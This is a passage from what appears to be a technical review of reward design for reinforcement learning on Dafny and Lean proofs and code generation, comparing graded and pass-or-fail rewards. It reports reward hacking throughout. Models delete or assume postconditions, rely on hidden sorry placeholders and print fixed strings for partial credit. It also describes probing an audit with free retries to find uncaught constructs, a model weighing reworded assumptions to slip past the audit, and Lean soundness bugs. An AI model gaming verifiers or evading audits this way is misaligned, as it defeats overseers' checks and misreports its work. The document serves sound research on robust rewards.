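Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. "Verified" here means that both the verifier and the audit accept the submission. (Read literally, the printed formula would also give the bonus to an altered task, but the paper's text and logs rule this out. The nearly empty file that Dafny accepted scored 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.)

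Four submissions for the array search show the order this produces:

| Submission | Calculation | Score | Range for this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct loop with both invariants | 1 + 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Correct loop with only the range invariant | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 to 1 |
| Third postcondition deleted | 1 − 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 |
| Third postcondition assumed | 1 − 3 | −2 | −3 to −2 |

Without the audit, the last two submissions would each score 3, the same as the real proof. With the audit, the submission that deletes a postcondition gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of +2.65 in the group with seven honest partial proofs. A submission that fails both checks scores between −4 and −3.

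Ma and colleagues want every altered submission to rank below every honest one, but the best altered submission and the worst honest one, such as a program that doesn't compile, both score zero. In code generation, altered submissions should often score zero, because a weakened task that verifies has no reported failures and therefore a ratio of 1. If every honest attempt in a group fails to compile, training does nothing to discourage an altered one that also scores zero.

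A related problem occurs when every submission in a group alters the task. The score then ranks them by how few failures the verifier reported, so training favors the most effective alteration. Giving all altered submissions the same score, say −1, would fix both problems.

Never submitting scores −1.5, which is between the scores for the two kinds of cheating. Ma and colleagues describe this as higher than the score for any dishonest attempt, but it is higher only than the score for assumed proofs, since an altered task that passes the proof check never scores below −1. This ordering probably does little harm, because a model that has made no progress can return the placeholder unchanged and score 0.

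A reward doesn't need negative scores to rank cheating below honest partial proofs. *SpecRL* gives 0 to any submission that contains an assumption or changes the program's code, and 0.2 to an honest one that compiles but doesn't verify. Cheating therefore ties only with output that the script can't use at all.

### Cheating when retries are free

Large penalties help when the audit is imperfect. Suppose a model gets one submission and the audit catches a share q of assumed proofs. An assumed proof scores 3 if the audit misses it and −2 if the audit catches it, so its expected score is 3 − 5q. If the honest alternative is worth 0.5, cheating has the higher expected score only when q is below 50%. If a caught proof scored 0 instead of −2, that threshold would rise to about 83%.

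However, because sessions in this environment keep their best score, a model can secure the 0.5 first and then try one assumption after another. No penalty, however large, can then lower its score, so it has a reason to look for gaps in the audit. The model can also run the audit without submitting, and the result shows which construct it flagged.

Retries without a penalty can be useful. After submitting the nearly empty file, the model in that session restored the program, found the missing invariant and finished with the full score of 3. But the same rule would probably also protect a model that was deliberately testing the audit. A designer could guard against this by penalizing the whole session for any failed proof check, while leaving other mistakes unpenalized.

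### The two halves of the audit

For the specification check, the environment stores the task's signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations in parsed form, extracts the same parts from each submission, and requires them to match. Changes to layout, comments or the order of independent clauses pass, but a weakened, strengthened, missing or extra clause fails. The model may still add assertions inside a method, because Dafny has to prove them. Since any substantive difference fails, the designer doesn't have to foresee how a model might weaken the task.

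The proof check can't work this way because a valid proof can take many forms. Instead, it searches the submission for constructs that make the verifier accept something unproved. These are unchecked assumptions, lemmas stated without proof, and directives that exclude part of the program from verification. The check ignores any that the task's author put there. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a list of such constructs is only as strong as its coverage of the language. If the list omits one, a model that finds it can score 3 on any task.

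A strict comparison also penalizes harmless changes. In annotation repair, the model must leave the code alone. In the session with the nearly empty file, the model's first attempt rewrote a `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop. The attempt had a ratio of 1 but scored 0 because the audit rejected the change. The error message listed the lines to restore, and the model restored them on its next turn.

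### What happened to audit failures in training

Before training, 10–45% of submissions failed the audit. That share fell in every DafnyBench run, ending near zero for the 35-billion-parameter model on both tasks. The same model ended at 0.4% on SWE-Proof code generation. In two further runs, where the model also had to fix the real Python project, no submission failed the proof check.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models stop trying these routes once doing so no longer earns reward. The evidence that they stopped altering specifications is good, because the comparison is close to exact. But the rate of alteration was high before the models were trained on any reward, so many of the early failures were probably careless edits, like the rewritten loop, rather than cheating.

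A falling rate of assumed proofs shows only that detected cheating stopped. A model that had found a construct missing from the list would also have no audit failures, and its share of verified programs would rise. Nothing in the published logs suggests that this happened, but the audit can't rule it out because such a model would have evaded it.

A better test is a second check that training never uses. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 paper, used one on puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards often listed the correct label for each train instead of finding the rule, and the verifier accepted the lists. The researchers then checked the same answers against logically equivalent versions of the puzzles, where real rules still worked but lists of labels failed. Training with the ordinary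 verifier produced the shortcut, and using the stricter check in training eliminated it.

For program proofs, the equivalent would be a stronger proof check, or people reading a sample of accepted programs. Reading the model's reasoning can help too, as long as the reward doesn't depend on it. Ma and colleagues audit only the submitted program because earlier research found that penalizing reasoning about cheating teaches models to hide it.

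### A task with no solution

One logged code-generation task was impossible. Given any two numbers more than 2 apart, a method had to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such whole number exists for 4 and 8, since 2 squared is 4 and 3 squared is 9.

The model noted this in a comment in the program, then added an assumption that made Dafny accept the method. The ratio was 1, and because the submission also failed the specification check, it scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit, but it ran out of space before submitting anything else.

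Ma and colleagues rightly present this as a shortcut that the audit caught, but it also shows a limit of the scoring. The model disclosed its assumption, but a disclosed assumption gets the same score as a hidden one. The model could have earned partial credit by solving the other methods in the file and leaving this one empty, but it had no way to report that the task was impossible.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems in Lean, includes a prompt for the model to conclude whether a theorem is provable or unprovable. If an answer of "unprovable" earned reward, it would need checking too, or the model could use it to avoid hard problems. In this task, the counterexample 4 and 8 would have been enough, because the verifier can check it.

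### When the model writes the specification

The specification check works only if there is an original specification to compare with. If the model has to write the specification, writing a weak one is not tampering, so the reward has to distinguish strong specifications from weak ones.

The figures from *Re:Form* show how much its extra reward, for specifications at least as strong as a reference, changed the results:

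| Model size and reward | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, verification only | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion, with the extra reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion, verification only | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion, with the extra reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification-only reward, the smallest model's output passed verification as often as that of a model 28 times larger. The verification rate no longer measured ability, because any model can raise it by writing weaker postconditions. Some postconditions were true regardless of what the code did, such as `11 > 10` for the code that sets up a game board.

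For a method that looks for a princess on a grid, the model trained only on verification wrote a specification guaranteeing that each returned coordinate was at least −1 and less than the grid size. The model trained with the extra reward also guaranteed in its specification that the returned square held the princess, and that two coordinates of −1 meant there was no princess. That specification was stronger than the reference, which didn't cover a grid with no princess.

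The extra reward is all or nothing, so it stops helping once a specification is as strong as the reference, and references can be weak. *SpecRL* gives the example of a method that searches a list for an item by name. The reference requires only that the item is in the list if the method returns true. A method that always returned false would satisfy it.

*SpecRL* runs the real code, changes the outputs to impossible ones, and counts how many the specification rules out. Of eight impossible outputs for one method in the code, the reference specification ruled out two. The specification from a model trained with a reward like *Re:Form*'s ruled out five and received full credit, though it missed items that were not first in the list. The specification from the model trained on the graded count ruled out all eight.

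This graded credit makes up half of *SpecRL*'s reward, and a specification earns it only if it verifies. Without that requirement, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's specifications ruled out 29.4% of impossible results instead of 22.2%, but fewer of them verified than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write stronger specifications, including ones that Dafny could not prove for the code. Models can therefore game a reward for strength alone, just as they can game one for verification alone.

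### Accepted Lean proofs that prove nothing

Lean theorems usually come with a fixed statement, and a reward script typically accepts any proof that compiles and doesn't contain `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, showed in August that this check is not enough. They ran three existing provers on several benchmarks and used Lean to list the unproved assumptions behind each accepted theorem. Many of the accepted PutnamBench proofs from one prover, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, depended on the same placeholder that `sorry` uses, although the word never appeared in the proofs.

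| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the usual check | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts added five accepted proofs, but only one of them was valid. The tree search used Lean's acceptance as part of its reward, so an accepted but invalid proof could steer it towards more invalid proofs. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that the search caused the higher counts, and they found no accepted but invalid proofs from the other two provers.

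They trained no models themselves, so they did not observe a model learning to cheat. But Ren and colleagues, who built the prover, had already reported that it exploited this weakness. Its main training reward was pass-or-fail, and it may well have learned the exploit while training on that reward.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives more direct evidence. It identifies nine patterns of cheating in code that a reward-hacking version of the prover wrote and Lean compiled. As a defense, the developers parse the original problem and the submitted proof and check that they are consistent.

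Using Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on is safer than searching the text for forbidden words. A script can reject any theorem that depends on axioms beyond the few used in ordinary Lean mathematics, so the proof check no longer relies on a list of known tricks. Vamshi and Yang note that this still assumes that Lean's own guarantees hold.

Those guarantees failed several times in 2026. Release notes from Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a bug in the kernel, the small trusted core, that let a malicious metaprogram (code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file) get any theorem approved. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Six days later, Lean fixed a second kernel bug that did work against comparator.

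According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers pushed a fix for the second bug within an hour of the report. The flaw was in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. But the original false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, which had a different bug.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct. A faulty text-handling function outside the kernel caused the error.

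None of these reports involves a model exploiting the flaw during training. However, people using GPT-5.6 models found the first kernel bug and the text-handling bug, so a capable prover with millions of attempts might find others. Developers can reduce the risk by forbidding metaprograms, keeping Lean up to date, and rechecking accepted proofs with an independent checker in a separate process.

### Pass-or-fail rewards get gamed too

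Removing partial credit does nothing to stop this kind of cheating, because the model is gaming the verdict itself. Pass-or-fail rewards can even strengthen the cheating on hard problems, because when every honest attempt in a group fails, GRPO reinforces a single dishonest success as strongly as it would a real proof.

*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. According to the paper, when the model's honest attempts failed, these copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, so normalization reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a stronger model, which hacked more subtly by rewriting the simple operations and leaving the ones worth optimizing unchanged, until a stricter check gave such answers a reward of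 0.

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a cheat caught by an audit scores 0, the same as an honest failure. If a group of attempts contains no valid proof, they all score 0, and training does nothing to discourage the cheat. A graded score can put the cheat below the honest failures, so the model learns not to tamper with the task even from such a group.

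## Partial credit compared with pass-or-fail rewards

Models game both kinds of reward, so the choice between them also depends on which one trains a model to prove more. The cleanest test is to train the same model twice and change only the reward. Ma and colleagues did this with their 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench, using the same environment, settings and number of steps for both runs. To earn the pass-or-fail reward, a submission had to pass both the verifier and the audit. They also fine-tuned the model to imitate DafnyBench's own solutions.

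| Training | Code generation, 124 held-out tasks | Annotation repair, 129 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 (66.1%) | 87 (67.4%) |
| Imitating reference proofs | 66 (53.2%) | about 79 (60.9%) |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 88 (71.0%) | 97 (75.2%) |
| Graded reward | 116 (93.5%) | 99 (76.7%) |

The graded reward led by 28 programs on code generation and by two on annotation repair. On test sets this small, a rate near 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the two-program gap is not evidence that either reward is better for repair. The 28-program gap is far too large to be explained by which programs happened to be in the test set. But there is only one result for each reward, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

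These figures are slightly too high for every trained model, because Ma and colleagues tested each run on the held-out tasks every five steps and reported the best result. Choosing the best of twenty or more noisy results probably adds a few points under both rewards, so it can't explain a gap of 22 points. The graded model also did well on the 131 tasks of HumanEval-Dafny, which weren't used to choose the best result. Its success rate at code generation there rose from 67.9% to 92.4%. There is no pass-or-fail result for that set.

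The two code generation runs also used different proof specialists. A proof specialist is a copy of the model trained only on annotation repair and then frozen. It rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the session keeps whichever version scores higher. The pass-or-fail run used a specialist trained with the pass-or-fail reward. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because a graded run without any specialist still verified 110 programs, 22 more than the pass-or-fail run with one.

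The integrity penalties are a more serious complication, because only the graded run scored altered specifications below nearly all honest failures. Untrained models often altered the specification, so some of the 28 programs may be due to the penalties rather than the credit for obligations. A third run that kept the penalties and gave every honest failure 0 could separate the two effects, but Ma and colleagues don't report one.

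### Why the gap differs between tasks

The two rewards have nearly the same effect on training once an attempt in the group verifies, so the gap between them should come mainly from groups in which every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues explain their code generation result this way.

The average success rate doesn't show how often every attempt in a group fails. The untrained model solved about two thirds of both the code generation and the repair tasks. If it had a 66% chance on every task, a group of eight attempts would almost never fail completely, and 96% of groups would contain both successes and failures. If it always solved two thirds of the tasks and never solved the rest, a third of the groups would fail completely and none would be mixed. A pass-or-fail reward would work well in the first case and not at all in the second. Code generation may be closer to the second case than repair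 is, and counting the all-failed groups on each task would show whether it is.

The list of obligations may also matter. In repair, the list leaves out obligations that Dafny can prove from the supplied code alone. Failed attempts therefore probably tie more often than in code generation, where the placeholder leaves nearly all of them unproved.

The comparison covers only one model size. With the graded reward, models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gained 8 to 13 percentage points on code generation, while the largest model gained 27. The graded reward's advantage over a pass-or-fail reward could also be much smaller for the smaller models.

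### Starting from almost no proofs

Partial credit should matter most where a model hardly ever succeeds. The programs in SWE-Proof represent fixes to real Python projects. The 35-billion-parameter model repaired 3.1% of the held-out SWE-Proof proofs before training with the graded reward and 68.8% afterward. These percentages fit 1 and 22 tasks out of 32, although Ma and colleagues report 58 held-out tasks. On SWE-Proof code generation, the model's success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%, or to 87.5% without the specialist.

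Ma and colleagues call the repair result their clearest evidence that partial credit lets training progress when almost nothing verifies. The rise is impressive, but the experiment had no pass-or-fail control. If the model had a 3.1% chance of success on every task, about 22% of groups of eight would contain a success. Those groups would have given a pass-or-fail reward a training signal, and it might have reached a similar level more slowly.

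Smaller models made no lasting progress on the same task with the same partial credit. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never repaired a single held-out proof. Those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters peaked at one or two proofs out of 58 and ended at zero, even though Ma and colleagues extended the largest model's run to 120 steps. These proofs involve tracking which parts of memory each of several routines may read or change. A graded score can rank a model's failed attempts, but the model still has to produce the missing pieces by chance before training can reinforce them.

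### The case against partial credit

Most of the evidence against partial credit comes from ordinary programming, where a reward can count passed tests. DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter model, learned to write code from a pass-or-fail reward in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, a program earned reward only if it passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. The aim was to keep the model from printing memorized answers or handling only simple cases. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* also says the choice was meant to avoid reward hacking.

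The result shows that a strict reward can work. DeepCoder solved 60.6% of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. But the danger of partial credit was a prediction, since Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the developers' own summary of the model, reports no run that used it. A model that already solves half of such problems is also unlikely to need partial credit.

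*Agnostics* (2025) did observe the hack while training a 4-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems in Lua, a small scripting language. A program earned 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for finishing without an error but giving a wrong answer. During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions. The model often wrote that it was producing a draft, then output a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem. On Lua problems, the models trained this way scored below a related model trained on Fortran.

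The threshold inequality given earlier predicts this. Printing "0" never crashes, so it reliably earns 0.2. Suppose half of the model's failed real attempts crash, so that a failed attempt earns 0.1 on average. Printing "0" then has a higher expected reward than a real attempt on any problem where the model succeeds less than 11% of the time. The scheme is also very similar to Tan's, which gave 0.1 to Dafny programs that build, so the same problem could arise with proofs.

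Not every partial score invites such a crude trick. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared a pass-or-fail reward with the share of tests passed. They used three base models, sampled 16 attempts per problem and trained every run for 768 steps. They also tried RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the results on 403 new problems:

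| Model and algorithm | Solved in one attempt: pass-or-fail / share of tests | Solved in 16 attempts: pass-or-fail / share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 40.9% | 57.6% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 40.8% | 58.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 44.2% | 59.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 28.8% |

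With GRPO, partial credit made the first model learn faster early on, but the advantage disappeared. The speed-up was weaker with RLOO, which fits the earlier point that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small partial scores. By the end, that model's two GRPO runs had the same outcome, solved or failed, on 97% of the training problems. With 16 attempts, training with the pass-or-fail reward gave results about two points higher in all four comparisons.

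The partial scores were detailed enough, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different values. Li and colleagues instead blame what the scores measured. A brute-force program can pass most tests without being close to a full solution, while a nearly correct program with one small bug can fail most of them. Partly correct programs in the same group therefore push the model in different directions, and these updates tend to cancel out.

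*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that a reward should account for some tests being harder than others. When Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, the first model solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% in 16, no better than before. They also tried partial credit for the first third of training and pass-or-fail after that, which gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as pass-or-fail alone.

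Why did partial credit do so much better for Ma and colleagues? One candidate is the bonus for a complete proof, which the share of tests lacks. Take a group of eight in which one program passes every test, three pass 90% and four pass none. The advantages come to:

| Program | Pass-or-fail | Share of tests | Share of tests, plus 2 for passing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | +2.65 | +1.16 | +2.38 |
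| Passes 90% (each of three) | −0.38 | +0.94 | +0.20 |
| Passes none (each of four) | −0.38 | −1.00 | −0.74 |

When the reward is only the share of tests passed, the three faulty programs together get more than twice the advantage of the correct one, and the bonus reverses this. Ma and colleagues used a bonus when they gave credit for tests in a version of SWE-Proof where the model also had to fix the real project. The reward was the share of failing tests that the fix made pass, minus the share of working tests that it broke, plus 3 for a complete fix. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, though this run has no pass-or-fail control either.

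The problems also differed. Each of the two runs that Li and colleagues compared problem by problem solved about 77% of its training problems at least once, so partial credit could not help much. A proof obligation also covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only one, so a brute-force program that works on small cases earns less partial credit from obligations than from tests. No experiment supports either explanation.

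For mathematical proofs in Lean, the best comparison is much closer to a tie. With Kim and Yun's step scores, the model solved about three more MiniF2F problems than with the verdict alone. The most extreme result against partial credit also comes from work graded by tests. The Stanford repair controller fell to zero with bonuses and solved 73.6% without them.

### Choosing problems the model can sometimes solve

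A designer can also keep the pass-or-fail reward and make successes more frequent, most directly by choosing problems that the model solves some of the time. Luo and colleagues, who developed DeepCoder, found that some popular collections were too easy for their model and others had many flawed tests. Both gave the model useless or misleading rewards. They chose about 24,000 problems and filtered some of them by difficulty before training.

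The alternative is to sample attempts first and discard every group whose rewards are all equal, as Tan did. This keeps each training batch full of useful groups, but the discarded attempts still take time to generate and check. At a 1% success rate, the model has to attempt about 13 problems, eight times each, to find one useful group. Agentica avoided this method because it adds significant running time. Filtering in advance takes less compute, but the measurements go out of date as the model improves. With either method, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

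Tan proposes, but does not test, a curriculum that starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves to harder ones as it improves. A curriculum needs easier problems that teach the right skills, but the easiest problems in a collection may be easy because their specifications are weak.

Tan's second experiment shows the difficulty. After the first model had exploited weak and leaky specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. A new run with the same 7-billion-parameter model started at a held-out reward of 0.003, reached 0.247 at step 120, and fell to 0.097 by step 150. The cleaner tasks made the reward more honest and much harder to earn. (The model also had to answer in a new format, which may account for part of the low start.)

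The reward on training problems also fell over the same steps, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the fall. This run still gave 0.1 for programs that built without verifying. A model would earn the final reward of 0.097 if 97% of its programs built and none verified. At the peak, at least 16% of programs must have verified. The model may therefore have shifted toward safe programs that only build, which is the risk of giving a weak model partial credit. Tan gives no breakdown that would confirm this, and up to 9.7% of the final programs could have verified.

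### Smaller tasks and worked examples

Splitting a hard problem into separate tasks, each with its own verdict, also produces more successes. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from subgoals this way. The proof specialist applies the same idea to programs by repairing annotations, which is the proof half of code generation. In 1,589 held-out DafnyBench sessions, the agent's own programs verified 61.9% of the time. The specialist raised that to 72.3% by turning 165 failures into successes. It never lowered a score, because the session keeps the better version.

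The method requires a second training run, which takes about a week on 32 GPUs at the largest model size, and an extra call to the verifier for every submission. It fails when the specialist is as weak as the model it helps. On DafnyBench it made no difference at 1.7 billion parameters, and on SWE-Proof it did not help at any size below 35 billion, where the specialist had hardly ever completed a proof.

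Supervised fine-tuning on finished proofs before reinforcement learning could give a model its first successes. But Ma and colleagues found that after learning to imitate reference proofs, their model solved 16 fewer programs in code generation and about eight fewer in repair. They suggest that a finished proof shows a successful result but not which change to try after an error. Another likely cause is that the model trained on single answers but was tested in sessions of up to 20 turns, so fine-tuning may have weakened its ability to use the verifier.

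This test used imitation to replace reinforcement learning, not to prepare for it. The model could also already solve two thirds of the tasks, so imitation could lower its success rate more than that of a model that never completes a proof. Tan suggests that better examples would each contain a failed program, the verifier's message and the repaired program. A person or a stronger model would have to make the repairs.

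### Several chances to pass

Letting a model read the errors and try again gives it more chances to earn an honest pass. Tan tried this on the filtered tasks with a 30-billion-parameter model and up to four attempts per problem. Each retry showed the model the original problem, its latest program and Dafny's errors. A proof on attempt t earned

$$R = 0.75^{\,t-1}$$

so success was worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, 0.56 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth. This discount also creates a signal in groups where every session succeeds, because the quicker ones earn more. It does nothing for groups where every session fails. Tan kept the 0.1 for programs that only built, so this was not a pure pass-or-fail reward.

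The share of held-out problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%. Tan's abstract reports that the verified pass rate improved from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the earlier 7-billion-parameter model's final reward, which includes credit for building. The two systems also differed in size, training method and number of attempts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra attempts.

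Judging by the logs, later attempts seem to have contributed little directly. Of the 90 successful validation sessions, 87 needed only one attempt, and only three of the 233 sessions that began with a failure recovered. The model had mainly become better at writing a program the first time. The share of its answers that were not in the required format fell from about 70% to 1–2%. The share of answers that built rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share that verified reached only about 10%.

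In one session, the model wrote a real loop with an invariant that Dafny couldn't prove, then replaced the whole program with an empty body. The empty body built, so it earned 0.1 under Tan's rules, the same as the serious attempt. Repair worked much better for Ma and colleagues. Their trained model recovered from more than half of its failed first submissions in code generation, but it started out more capable and had 20 turns.

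A stronger starting model reduces the need for all these methods. Under the same conditions as the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% of the DafnyBench code generation tasks and 95.4% of the repair tasks. A model at that level would rarely fail all eight attempts at a DafnyBench task, so it would usually have a success to learn from under a pass-or-fail reward. But it would have little left to learn from DafnyBench, and groups in which every attempt fails would reappear on harder problems.
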